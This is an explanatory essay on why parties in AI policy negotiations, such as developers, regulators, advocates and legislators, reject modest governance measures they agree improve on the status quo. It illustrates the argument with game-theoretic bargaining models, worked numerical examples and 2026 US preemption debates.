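# Why actors with different long-run goals reject modest AI governance measures they agree are improvements

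## What counts as rejecting an agreed improvement

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that constrain how companies build and release AI. In the long run, some of the parties who bargain over it want developers to stay mostly free of binding rules, some want governments to license powerful models, and some want development to stop. They can still agree that a small step, such as a duty to report safety incidents, would improve on present policy. Such a step can still fail because one party expects that adopting it would make that party's long-run goal harder to achieve.

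In June 2026, two members of the US House released a draft law that paired safety rules for the largest AI models with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build them. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia signed a letter against the draft, although he had written a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He accepts a federal role on catastrophic risks, but he told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

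Whether Fiefia turned down something he thought was better than what he had depends on what "better" includes and exactly what he was offered.

### Better today and better overall

The default is the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on anything new. For the House draft, the default was no comprehensive federal AI statute, plus whatever laws the states had passed. In many negotiations, the last agreement becomes the default for the next round. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) showed that players who know this disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed.

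A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the default. Fiefia's Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, after a White House office wrote that it was "categorically opposed". The bill needed the Senate's consent but not the White House's, however much its letter mattered, so of the two, only the Senate was a veto player. Most parties in AI policy, including companies and advocacy groups, also have no vote and can only persuade someone who does. For them, rejecting a measure means campaigning or lobbying against it.

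A modest measure changes present policy by less than at least one party ultimately wants. An agreed improvement is a measure that every party says is better than the default, judged only by its immediate effects. A party's long-run goal is the policy it would choose if it alone could set policy permanently.

With those terms the puzzle mostly stops being puzzling. Let *g* be what a party gains from the measure's immediate effects. Let *V* be the value it puts on reaching its long-run goal, *p₀* its estimate of the chance of getting there if the default stays, *p₁* its estimate if the measure passes, and *δ* a discount factor between 0 and 1 for the fact that the goal lies in the future. The party does better by refusing whenever

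*g* < *δ*(*p₀* − *p₁*)*V*.

Suppose a measure gives a party a gain of 1 today, and the party values its long-run goal at 50 and applies a discount factor of 0.8. If it thinks the measure cuts the chance of reaching the goal from 10% to 5%, the discounted loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 50 = 2, and it should refuse. If it thinks the chance falls only to 8%, the discounted loss is 0.8, and it should accept. The decision depends on whether the chance falls to 5% or 8%, and nobody knows how to measure that difference.

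So a refusal can be rational and still be badly mistaken if the forecast behind it is wrong. When *V* is enormous, as it is for somebody who thinks human survival depends on the final shape of AI law, tiny changes in probability outweigh any immediate gain. Such a person can talk themselves into refusing or accepting almost anything based on a guess about those probabilities.

One reason a modest improvement might lower the chance of a larger one is entrenchment, where a measure becomes hard to repeal or replace once adopted. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had this in mind when he complained, in a statement that ArcaMax carried, that the June draft would turn the floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". The opposite side has the same worry. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that in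 May Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said that the longer Congress waits while states legislate, the harder it gets to override them.

In a slippery slope, adopting one measure makes a further, unwanted measure more likely, so the party fears the next step more than this one. A complacency effect occurs when a modest measure reduces support for a stronger one because the problem now seems solved. A party can also lose bargaining leverage if it trades the one concession the other side badly wanted for a small reform and has nothing left to offer for the large one.

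### Four conditions

Opposition to a small reform is common, and most of it has nothing to do with any of this. A case counts as the rejection of an agreed improvement only if it meets four conditions:

1. The actor says that the measure beats present policy on its immediate effects.
2. The actor opposes the measure anyway.
3. The actor's stated or evident reason concerns later outcomes.
4. Immediate cost, or some other motive, does not suffice to explain the opposition.

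The first condition rules out more candidates than one might expect, because people who oppose a bill rarely say what is good about it. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the June draft, writing in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment". That could mean the draft was worse than nothing, or that it was better than nothing but too small. Only the second meaning would satisfy the condition, and the phrase doesn't show which one the commission meant.

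Rejecting a measure also means actually opposing it, since criticism is easy to make and often friendly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, criticized the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the draft's safety provisions, but fell well short of rejecting it. The group objected that the bill leaves the initial decision to release a risky model with the company that built it. It also credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment, and said it looked forward to the sponsors' continued work.

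The cost condition depends on whether the actor would still object if complying were free and the other motives were absent. Sometimes the record is enough to tell, for instance when a company already does voluntarily what the rule would require. Often it isn't, and the verdict is then "unclear".

Fiefia said he opposed the draft because of risks that would appear while states could not respond. But the relevant judgement is about the whole package as offered, and a legislator who likes incident reporting and hates the freeze has not said that the two together are an improvement. The freeze also has immediate as well as later effects. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, named two California statutes the freeze would reach, one on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI content.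 A Californian who values those laws would lose them at once, and could oppose the package for its immediate effects alone. Fiefia's own bill had already failed, so in his case the freeze threatened a law that Utah might pass later. His case comes close to qualifying, but it does not qualify without a statement from him that the whole package was better than the default.

### Other reasons to say no

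Direct cost is the most mundane explanation and should usually be considered first. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the cost of complying with many different sets of rules explains that request, there is no need to appeal to where the industry thinks the law is heading.

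Factual disagreement can also look like a clash of long-run goals. Fiefia signed a letter predicting that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures. Someone who believes that and someone who expects courts to read the clause narrowly disagree about what the measure does, but they may want the same future.

A party may also be bluffing when it says no, in the hope of better terms. In June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group Encode joined a coalition that gathered petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against federal preemption (a federal law overriding state laws). The sponsors then offered the FRONTIER Act with a narrower preemption clause, which Encode's general counsel called "meaningfully better" than the earlier draft, in remarks published by Capitol Releases. This sequence doesn't show whether Encode's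 June opposition was partly a bid for a better draft or whether Encode simply disliked the old terms and liked the new ones more.

Economists have a standard model of this kind of waiting. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (working paper 1989, journal version 1991), Alesina and Drazen asked why governments let ruinous deficits continue when every group agrees that they must end. They model the delay as a war of attrition in which whoever concedes first pays more than half of the new taxes. Neither side knows how much the delay hurts the other, so each holds out, hoping that the other is hurt more and will concede first. A group gives in when its loss from waiting another moment equals the chance that its rival gives in during that moment, multiplied by what the group would gain if that happened. The model predicts that groups eventually accept terms they had earlier called unacceptable,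 and Alesina and Drazen point out that Poincaré's successful French stabilisation of 1926 closely resembled his programme of 1924. In this model, both sides want the same reform and disagree about who should pay for it. Parties negotiating AI rules may also have different long-run goals, and outsiders can easily confuse the two situations.

Distrust of enforcement reduces the immediate gain a party expects from a measure. A party can approve of every line of a rule and still expect the regulator to ignore it, or companies to avoid it by exploiting its definitions. Such a party thinks the measure would improve on the default if the regulator were competent, but doesn't expect it to do so in practice.

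Actors may also reject an agreed improvement out of hostility to the other side, though this explanation is somewhat neglected. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) proves that when a reform needs everyone's approval, one sufficiently spiteful player can block it even though it would benefit every player, including the spiteful one. Suppose a reform gives one player 2 and its rival 5, and the first player counts each unit of the rival's gain as half a unit of loss to itself. The first player then values the reform at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and votes no. Online arguments between AI companies and their critics make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that spite decided any particular vote.

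The last rival is uncertainty about who gains, and it is the most interesting, because it produces something that looks almost exactly like the rejection of an agreed improvement without anybody having a long-run strategy. The result comes from Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*. Rescaled to whole numbers, their example runs as follows. Of 100 voters, 40 know that a reform will gain them 1 each. Among the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group they belong to. Each of them therefore expects

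(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3,

and votes against. The reform fails by 60 to 40. Had it passed, 60 people would have been better off and 40 worse off, for a net gain of 20, and everybody knew those totals beforehand. No one in the example is irrational or even averse to risk.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that hurts most of them. In a companion example, 90 of 100 voters are unsure of their fate, and of these, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067. Each expects to gain about 0.015 on average, so all 90 vote for the reform. Fernandez and Rodrik still find a bias towards the default, because a reform that passes reveals its losers, who may repeal it, while a rejected reform reveals nothing and so stays rejected. They had in mind Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business opposed trade liberalisation but became its staunchest defender after authoritarian governments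 imposed it.

Ciccone (2004), in a comment on *Resistance to Reform*, disputed its claim about repeal. A reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it favours. Once they have moved, they will vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it at the start with full knowledge. Because reforms can become entrenched in this way, anyone who dislikes where a reform leads has a reason to stop it before it gains these supporters.

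The 60 voters fail the opening condition, since each expects to lose. But a newspaper could correctly report that a majority had blocked a reform that would have left a majority better off, and a reader could easily and wrongly infer a deeper strategy. This kind of uncertainty is common in AI policy. A small developer, for example, may not know whether an audit rule will give it a seal of approval or put it out of business.

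### What public statements can show

Almost all the evidence about motives in AI policy comes from what people chose to say in public, and it is distorted in both directions.

Actors overstate long-run reasons when their short-run ones sound bad. "This bill would set a dangerous precedent" sounds better in a hearing than "this bill would cost us money", and an organisation that never intends to support a rule can claim to be waiting for a stronger one. Anyone who takes such statements at face value will count too many cases of actors rejecting an agreed improvement.

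Public statements also hide long-run reasons. An advocate who admits that a bill would help a little, and then asks legislators to kill it, gives the sponsors a quotation they can use to defend it. It is safer to call the bill worthless. A strategist with good message discipline who thought the measure was an improvement would therefore leave no record of thinking so, and would fail the opening condition. Joint letters make motives even harder to identify. For example, 203 state lawmakers signed the letter against the June draft, and there is no reason to think they all had the same motive.

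Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, compares an actor who protects its own income from the status quo with one who wants the whole system to underperform, and notes that the persistence of the status quo doesn't show which of them is at work. Likewise, the fact that an AI bill has stalled doesn't show which kind of actor is blocking it.

How people respond when a bill's terms change is better evidence of their reasons, where it exists. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary in which the FRONTIER Act's override of state law becomes floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive. People who opposed the bill only because it would stop states from going further should drop their opposition once the full text confirms the summary. If they still oppose it, they either had another reason from the start or have since found one.

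## Models where today's agreement is tomorrow's default

Most laws stay in force until somebody changes them. A party that agrees to a rule in bad times may need the other side's consent to repeal it in good times, and the other side may refuse. In Dziuda and Loeper's 2016 model, which is built around this fact, the players turn down changes that would benefit them both at the time, even though none of them is spiteful or fears a slippery slope or a complacent public.

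The model has two veto players and two possible policies, here "rule" and "no rule". At the start of each period circumstances change, and so does the value of the rule to each player. Both players see the new circumstances and vote, and the policy changes only if both vote for it. The resulting policy applies for that period and becomes the default for the next one.

### The developer and the regulator

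A two-period example shows the mechanism. Suppose an AI developer and a regulator must both consent to any change in policy. In dangerous times, a safety rule is worth +1 to the developer and +3 to the regulator. In calm times, it is worth −4 to the developer and +1 to the regulator, who still values the insurance. Having no rule is always worth 0 to both. Today is dangerous and there is no rule. Tomorrow will be calm with probability 0.5, and both players discount it by a factor of 0.9.

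Tomorrow is the last period, so nobody will look further ahead then. If tomorrow is dangerous, both will want the rule and will adopt it if they don't already have it, so today's choice makes no difference. If tomorrow is calm, the developer would block a new rule and the regulator would block the repeal of an old one, so whatever they chose today stays. By accepting the rule, the developer would gain 1 now but lose an expected 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8 later, so it refuses. It would accept only if the probability of calm were below 1/(0.9 × 4), or about 0.28.

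The refusal is rational under the general test, since 1 is less than 1.8. The 1.8 comes from a veto that the developer can foresee, rather than from a guess about political momentum.

Now let the rule lapse after one period, so that tomorrow starts with no rule whatever happens today. The expected totals over both periods are:

| Choice today | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.45 | 1.35 |
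| Rule that stays until both agree to drop it | −0.35 | 4.80 |
| Rule that lapses after one period | 1.45 | 4.35 |

The developer accepts the temporary rule. Compared with having no rule, the developer gains 1 and the regulator gains 3. The content of the rule is the same in both cases.

### What determines the bias

In the full model the players face this choice over and over. Each of them votes for the rule when its value to that player in the current period, *x*, is above a threshold *c*, and against it otherwise. A player who cared only about the present would have a threshold of 0. If *x* stands for the value of having the rule rather than not having it, the threshold is

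*c* = *δ* × (probability that the players disagree next period) × (average of *c* − *x* when they disagree).

The term *c* − *x* is what the player loses by entering a disagreement with the rule in force. It includes the loss from the rule in that period and the loss from starting the next period with the rule still in force.

For the developer in the example, the threshold in the last period is 0, the players disagree with probability 0.5, and the rule is then worth −4, so today's threshold is again 0.9 × 0.5 × (0 − (−4)) = 1.8. The regulator's threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.45, which is negative, so the regulator would keep a rule even if it were mildly harmful today. Suppose the rule already existed, and today were so calm that even the regulator would be 0.2 better off without it. The regulator would still veto repeal, because it would gain 0.2 today but lose an expected 0.45 tomorrow.

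So the bias affects both sides. In a 2010 draft, Dziuda and Loeper give the example of fiscal conservatives who are reluctant to raise public spending in a recession because they fear that liberals will block cuts once the economy recovers. A 2011 draft adds the opposite case, in which liberals refuse to cut spending in a boom.

A developer can expect to benefit from having a rule tomorrow and still vote against adopting it today, because only the periods of disagreement enter the formula. Suppose tomorrow will be either calm, as before, or so dangerous that the rule would be worth +10 to the developer. On average, the rule is then worth +3 to the developer tomorrow. The developer still refuses it today because the regulator would agree to the rule in severe danger anyway, so today's choice affects the outcome only if tomorrow is calm.

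The bias also reinforces itself. Adding a third period to the original example raises the developer's threshold in the first period from 1.8 to 2.97. The developer now knows that it will refuse a new rule tomorrow even if tomorrow is dangerous, so accepting a rule today would bind it in circumstances where it would otherwise have been free. With no final period, the threshold rises to 13.5, for a rule worth 1. Part of the reason at that point is simply that the rule is worth −1.5 to the developer in an average period, and a company in that position would oppose a permanent rule under almost any procedure. But much of the increase from two periods to three comes from the expectation of further refusals.

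Dziuda and Loeper give a more extreme example in the 2011 draft. Three legislators choose between two policies by simple majority, and the policy that the middle legislator usually dislikes is absent 69% of the time. The rules are then changed to protect that policy, so that a majority can adopt it but only a unanimous vote can repeal it. If the legislators ignored the future, the policy would be absent only 55% of the time. When they look ahead, it is absent 99.96% of the time, because the middle legislator won't help adopt a policy that a single supporter could then keep in place indefinitely. The threshold formula implies that the two legislators whose votes decide the outcome oppose each other in more than 99% of periods, although their immediate interests conflict in only about 31%.

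Making an AI safety law hard to repeal could lead actors with different long-run goals to reject it, even if they agree it is an improvement. Drafters should probably worry about this, because entrenchment helps only if the law passes.

### When the bargaining stops altogether

Dziuda and Loeper's 2016 article is best known for showing that negotiations can reach complete gridlock, where the players never agree to change anything even though periods keep arriving in which both would gain from the same change. They show that, under certain conditions, this can happen however small the difference between the players' preferences, provided the players are patient enough.

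Complete gridlock requires feedback between the players' bias and how long the default lasts. Patience makes each player more biased, more bias makes the default last longer, and a longer-lasting default matters more to a patient player. Patience alone is not enough, because today's policy affects a later period only if the players fail to agree at every point in between. For any fixed amount of bias in the opponent, a player's stake in today's default therefore stays finite, however patient the player is.

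The gridlock theorem in the 2011 draft has fairly demanding conditions. The players' preferences must be far enough apart, and their patience must be close to its upper limit. The draft also shows that if one player always values the rule more than the other does, and circumstances vary in the same way every period, the bias disappears at any given level of patience as the players' preferences converge. Players with very similar preferences therefore reach gridlock only if they are extraordinarily patient or can swap sides, so that neither knows which of them will want the rule next time.

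The near-twins result seems to fit two factions of legislators who both want some AI regulation, where either could end up as the stricter one depending on what happens in the next few years. It fits a developer and a regulator poorly, because they don't usually swap sides.

The same two players may also have more than one equilibrium. If each expects the other to be reasonable, being reasonable is the best response, because disagreements are rare and the default matters little. Stubbornness is likewise the best response when each expects the other to be stubborn. When one player always favours the rule more than the other does, both are better off in the less biased equilibrium, but neither can reach it by changing only its own behaviour.

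Adding veto players makes rejection more likely in two ways. More people have to agree, and the people whose consent is needed are more extreme, so they vote with more bias. Under a simple majority in a single chamber, one middle voter decides both adoption and repeal and has no reason to be biased. The US system is very different, with two chambers, a presidential veto and the filibuster.

Votes are therefore no more reliable than public statements as evidence of motives. *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) points out that legislators' voting records may misrepresent their beliefs. It also notes that the model isn't meant to explain all gridlock.

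### Agreeing on a worse rule

Economists widely recommend taxes for controlling pollution, because a tax achieves a given cut at lower cost than quotas or technology standards, but governments mostly use quotas and standards. The usual explanations are lobbying, electoral pressure and bureaucratic self-interest. In *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation that requires none of these. They argue that an inefficient rule is easier to repeal than an efficient one, because even the people who wanted it will be happy to give it up.

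Their model adds a clumsy rule to the two options that Dziuda and Loeper allow, no rule and a good rule. The clumsy rule is worse than the good one for both players in all circumstances. Neither player would choose it in a single period, but they may when they have future periods to consider.

Suppose the clumsy rule is worth 0.2 less to the developer than the good rule, and 1.5 less to the regulator. In dangerous times it is then worth +0.8 to the developer and +1.5 to the regulator. In calm times it is worth −4.2 and −0.5, so even the regulator wants to replace it. The regulator would replace it with the good rule, and the developer with no rule. In the model, whichever of them gets to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer chooses the replacement. If the regulator makes the offer a quarter of the time, accepting the clumsy rule today lowers the developer's expected later payoff by 0.9 × 0.5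 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.45. That is less than the 0.8 the developer gains today, so it accepts the clumsy rule even though it refused the good one.

The regulator is better off too. It gets some protection today and a better chance of the good rule tomorrow, because in calm times the developer would have blocked a move from no rule to the good rule. Here a flawed rule makes a better one more likely, which is the opposite of the complacency effect.

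Austen-Smith and colleagues find that this happens when polarization is moderate. If the regulator disliked even the good rule in calm times, both sides would repeal it once calm came, so the developer could safely accept it and the clumsy rule would not be needed. If the regulator valued the good rule at +3 in calm times, it would also prefer the clumsy rule to no rule. The developer could then get neither repealed, so it would refuse both. The clumsy rule helps only between these cases, when the regulator would keep the good rule in calm times but agree to repeal the clumsy one.

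A clumsy rule works best when it is much worse for the side that wants regulation and only slightly worse for the side that doesn't. It also works better when circumstances are likely to change, because otherwise there is little point in accepting a clumsy rule to make it easier to exit later.

Austen-Smith and colleagues' main example is the carbon tax. Republicans in Congress blocked market-based climate policy under President Obama, and in 2015 his administration regulated power plants directly instead. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that some key Republicans may have expected some kind of restriction and preferred the type that would be easier to repeal once Obama left office. They quote Jim Manzi, a conservative commentator, who wrote in 2008 that a carbon tax would most likely be "a one-way door". The next Republican administration began repealing the power plant rules. Austen-Smith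 and colleagues find it hard to imagine it trying to repeal a carbon tax whose revenue paid for cuts in other taxes.

This is thin evidence. Manzi had no vote in Congress, and his remark doesn't show what the legislators were thinking. The power plant rules also came from the administration, not from a deal Republicans had approved. So the case fits the part of the theory in which a party refuses the better instrument, but it fits the part in which both sides agree on the worse one much less well.

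The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, is arguably a closer match. In Austen-Smith and colleagues' reading, liberals accepted the law's complexity to get any regulation at all, and that complexity appealed to free-market members who expected to dismantle the law later. In 2017 the House voted 233 to 186 for a bill that would have undone large parts of it. But opponents try to repeal many laws, so the vote doesn't show that anyone chose the complexity with repeal in mind.

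### Sunset clauses

If the problem is that a rule stays in force, the obvious remedy is to make it expire. Dziuda and Loeper distinguish automatic sunset clauses, which apply to every policy change, from negotiated ones, which legislators must agree to each time. As of 2011, 24 US states had automatic clauses for state agencies, boards or commissions. Negotiated clauses include the four-year limit on many provisions of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 and the three-year limit on the state-law freeze in the June 2026 House draft.

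An automatic clause fixes tomorrow's default in advance, so today's vote has no effect on tomorrow's bargaining. Every player's threshold falls to zero, and each votes for the policy they prefer under current circumstances. Dziuda and Loeper concluded in their 2010 draft that an automatic clause raises total welfare under mild conditions. In that draft, they mostly assumed that each period's circumstances are independent of the last period's.

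The 2011 draft lets circumstances persist, and its conclusion is more qualified. For example, a long dangerous era in which both sides nearly always want a rule might be followed by a long calm one in which they nearly always don't. If the preset default is "no rule", every disagreement during the dangerous era ends with no rule, which is usually the worse outcome. Letting the last agreement stand can do better, because the players will have agreed on the right policy early in each era. The advantage was small in the cases Dziuda and Loeper computed, and they suspect it is small in general. A default that changes with circumstances would do better than both, but somebody has to choose it and decide when circumstances have changed.

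Another problem with negotiated clauses is that both sides must want them. In the two-period example, the regulator gets 4.35 from the temporary rule and 4.80 from the permanent one, so it has a reason to hold out for permanence. If it insists on a permanent rule and fails, it gets 1.35, so insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 87%. A regulator that mistakes the developer's refusal for a bluff could easily be that confident.

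Dziuda and Loeper show that the players gain jointly from a fixed default, but not that each player gains. The players may prefer different permanent defaults, and Dziuda and Loeper expect the same bias to affect both the dispute over procedure and the dispute over policy.

An expiry date also reassures people only as far as they believe it will hold. Temporary laws are often extended, which Austen-Smith and colleagues attribute to vested interests and the effort of legislating again. The developer will accept the rule only if it thinks the chance of the rule outlasting its date in calm times, against the developer's wishes, is below 1/1.8, or about 56%. A sceptical developer could therefore refuse a rule with a sunset clause for the same reason it refuses one without.

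Supporters of a rule worry that it will expire while they still need it. The example avoids this problem by assuming that, when there is danger, both sides renew the rule immediately and demand nothing in return. If a legislature takes a year to renew a rule, there is a period without it, and opponents who control the timetable can demand concessions to end that period.

A good rule with a sunset clause offers an exit without the waste of a clumsy rule. Yet Austen-Smith and colleagues report an example in which the players may still choose the clumsy rule even when adding a sunset clause carries no penalty. A clumsy rule has one practical advantage, because it takes up legislators' time only when circumstances justify repeal and not on a fixed date.

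### Negotiating today's policy and tomorrow's default separately

A sunset clause is one way to separate today's policy from the policy that applies if the next negotiation fails. *Explicit and implicit status-quo determination in dynamic bargaining* (Zápal 2012) studies this separation more generally. In its model, a committee's chair proposes a policy that can be placed on a line, such as an interest rate, and a second member must approve it. In some periods the two want the same policy and in others they don't, and they can't tell in advance which kind of period is coming.

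Zápal compares two procedures. Under one, the chosen policy automatically becomes the next default. Under the other, the chair proposes both a policy for now and a default for next time, and the two can differ.

Under the automatic procedure, the committee fails to adopt the policy both members want, even when they agree on it, because whatever they adopt will shape the next round. The committee soon reaches gridlock. When the chair can propose the current policy and the next default separately, the committee adopts the shared ideal whenever there is one, and policy keeps responding to events. For the developer and the regulator, such a deal could be "the rule applies now, and the default for next time is no rule", which is the temporary rule again. They could also agree on a strict rule for a crisis and a lighter one as the default.

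But this procedure also gives more power to whoever makes the proposals. With two things to set instead of one, the chair has more room to push through the policy she wants in periods of disagreement, and that policy can be too extreme for the committee. The automatic procedure prevents this abuse. Zápal finds that neither procedure is always better, and he proves his results only for conflicts that are fairly strong but not extreme. The power to propose would matter a great deal in AI legislation, where committee chairs and sponsors decide which packages reach a vote. A member who distrusts the sponsor might sensibly prefer the automatic procedure.

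### What the models assume

The refusals would disappear if the players could pay each other or sign a contract under which the rule switches off when calm returns. Accepting the permanent rule lowers the developer's total payoff by 0.8 and raises the regulator's by 3.45, so the regulator could buy the developer's consent for any amount in between and both would be better off. Austen-Smith and colleagues argue that such deals are rare in politics largely because no neutral party can verify the circumstances and enforce the terms. With AI, the parties would need to agree on who certifies that the danger has passed, which seems at least as hard as agreeing on the rule.

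Players in these models also can't build a reputation. Each vote depends on current circumstances and the current default, not on whether the other side kept its word last time. If the regulator could earn trust by repealing rules in calm periods, the developer might accept more of them. Austen-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that strategies based on past behaviour may in general allow more efficient outcomes, although such strategies don't help in their simplest case.

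Dziuda and Loeper also assume that today's policy has no effect on what people want tomorrow, which leaves out Ciccone's point that a reform creates its own supporters. An AI rule might create a compliance industry that lobbies to keep it, which would strengthen the developer's reason to refuse. Or the rule might turn out to be cheap to follow and its opponents might drop their objections, which would weaken that reason. The players in their model stay the same from one period to the next, whereas in models with changing officeholders, today's winners can worry about who will hold power later.

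An AI company also usually has no veto. Austen-Smith and colleagues count powerful interest groups among the possible veto players, which is reasonable for an industry that can reliably stop a bill. A company that can only write letters to legislators may get the permanent rule whatever it says. Opposing the rule therefore does less for its future bargaining position, and offering support in exchange for an expiry date may do more.

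The strongest assumption is that the parties foresee the next round. The players must know how likely each kind of future is and how the other side will behave in it, though they don't need to know each other's exact preferences. They also agree on whether the present is dangerous, because both can observe it. Real parties to AI policy constantly argue about that, and a developer that denies there is any danger now is not rejecting a measure that both sides agree is an improvement.

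A developer that doesn't consider repeal will accept the permanent rule and regret it if calm comes. A developer that does must estimate the chance of calm, and two companies with identical interests could take opposite sides on the same bill because one estimates 20% and the other 35%.

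## Models of waiting for a larger reform

The developer in the two-period example refuses a safety rule because it may later want the rule repealed. Advocates of strict regulation don't have this worry about a modest rule, since it moves policy in the direction they want, but they sometimes refuse one too. They may be holding out, that is, refusing an agreed improvement now in the hope of a larger change later.

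### Choosing the size of a reform

*Models of Reformmongering* (Hirschman, 1963) begins with a reform that can pass legally only if some conservatives and some progressives vote for it. Progressives always prefer a more sweeping version of the reform, and conservatives a less sweeping one. Versions above a certain size can pass only after a revolution. Hirschman's progressives welcome revolution because it would allow these larger reforms.

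Whoever drafts the bill therefore gains votes on one side and loses them on the other whenever its size changes. Suppose a legislature has 60 conservatives and 40 progressives, and some progressives vote against any bill that seems too small to be worth giving up the chance of a larger one. The votes might then look like this:

| Size of reform | Conservatives in favour | Progressives in favour | Total |
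|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| Medium | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Large | 6 | 40 | 46 |

Only the medium bill passes. If ten of its progressive supporters come to believe that a revolution is near, the same unchanged bill gets 46 votes and also fails. The drafter could win the ten back with a larger bill but would lose conservatives. The same belief might also frighten some conservatives into voting for the medium bill, which could then pass.

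Hirschman opposed waiting for revolution. Bianchi's *Hirschman and the Visiting-Economist Syndrome* describes how he argued for incremental gains against Latin American economists who favoured revolutionary solutions. He called winning such gains through bargaining and pressure "reformmongering". One of his examples was Colombia, where the politician Carlos Lleras Restrepo set up a National Agrarian Committee in 1960 that included every political tendency. Lleras Restrepo put pressure on absentee landlords while winning over or neutralising the modernising ones, and the country got a land reform law.

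Hirschman also noticed that Latin American policymakers tended to see a problem as either wholly solved or wholly unsolved. By Bianchi's account, they wrote off Colombia's land reform of the 1930s as a complete failure even though it brought desirable changes. Someone who thinks this way will reject modest reforms because they don't think the reforms improve anything, even though they will look as if they are strategically holding out for a larger one.

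### Why a bad default helps a reformer

In a democracy, reformers are more likely to wait for an election than for a revolution. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models waiting for an election. Policy is a point on a line, and in each of two periods a proposer makes an offer that a veto player accepts or refuses. As in Dziuda and Loeper's model, the first period's policy becomes the default in the second, but here an election between the periods may replace the proposer, the veto player or both.

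A veto player accepts any policy at least as close to her ideal as the default is. If the default lies 5 units to the right of her ideal, she will accept anything up to 5 units to the left of it. A proposer on the left can therefore move policy well past her ideal, and the worse the default is for her, the further the proposer can go. A modest reform moves the default closer to her ideal, so she has less reason to accept an extreme proposal.

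Suppose the line runs from no AI rules at +10 to a halt in AI development at −10. Present policy is at 2, and a modest reform, perhaps a duty to report safety incidents, would move it to 1. Each actor's payoff is minus the distance between the policy and the actor's ideal. A radical with an ideal of −10 can propose the reform today, and today's veto player, whose ideal is 0, would accept it. Both prefer 1 to 2. The radical will also make the proposal after the election.

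With probability *p*, the election produces a veto player who is an ally of the radical, with an ideal of −3. Otherwise it produces one with an ideal of 3, who wants policy to move the other way and blocks everything the radical would like. Policy after the election is then:

| Next veto player's ideal | If the default is still 2 | If the reform has made it 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (probability *p*) | −8 | −7 |
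| 3 (probability 1 − *p*) | 2 | 1 |

The reform gains the radical 1 now. Later, it costs the radical 1 if the ally wins and gains it 1 if she doesn't. If the radical gives the later period a weight of *w*, it refuses the reform whenever

*w*(2*p* − 1) > 1.

If *w* = 5, the radical refuses when *p* is above 0.6, but if *w* = 1, it never refuses, even when the ally is certain to win.

The weight *w* can represent how long the policy set after the election will last, relative to the time left before the election. If the election is a year away and the next policy will last five years, *w* is about 5. If the election is four years away and the next policy will last four years, *w* is about 1, and the radical should take the reform. Someone might therefore accept a modest law at the start of a term and, with the same goals, refuse it just before an election.

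In this example, the reform lowers what the radical can get by winning, not the chance that the radical's side wins. The radical also isn't bluffing, as a party in Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition might be, because everyone knows everyone else's ideal and no one is waiting for a rival to give in.

Holding out helps the radical only if the expected ally wants only modest change. Suppose her ideal were −5. She would accept anything down to −12 from a default of 2, and anything down to −11 from a default of 1, so the radical would get its ideal of −10 in both cases. Accepting the reform would then not hurt the radical later. Buisseret and Bernhardt find more generally that proposers have no reason to hold out when future veto players are more extreme than they are. So an advocate who says "wait until our real friends are in charge" is reasoning roughly backwards, since the radical needs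 a bad default only to win over people who don't want to go as far as it does.

### When the opponent offers the reform

Now suppose that an opponent with an ideal of +10 makes today's proposal, while the radical will still make the next one. Under the modest reform, the opponent loses 1 today. If the ally wins, policy will go to −7 instead of −8, so the opponent gains 1. If she loses, policy stays at 1 instead of 2, so the opponent loses another 1. The opponent therefore offers the reform whenever *w*(2*p* − 1) > 1, the same condition under which the radical would refuse it.

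The two conditions match because every possible policy lies between −10 and +10, so the two actors' distances from it always add up to 20 and whatever one gains the other loses. The opponent is making a forestalling concession, a small reform granted to prevent a larger one. Buisseret and Bernhardt prove a more general version of this result. If the radical is likely to make the next proposal, an ally is likely to hold the next veto, and both sides care enough about the future, the opponent proposes more reform today than the radical would. They interpret Britain's 1867 Reform Act as such a concession. They interpret left-wing resistance to House of Lords reform in 1969 and one group's opposition to the 2009 US climate bill as holding out for larger reforms, although that group worried about losing public pressure.

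A radical should be a little suspicious when an opponent offers a modest reform. If both sides have the same forecast, the opponent makes the offer only when the radical would do better without the reform.

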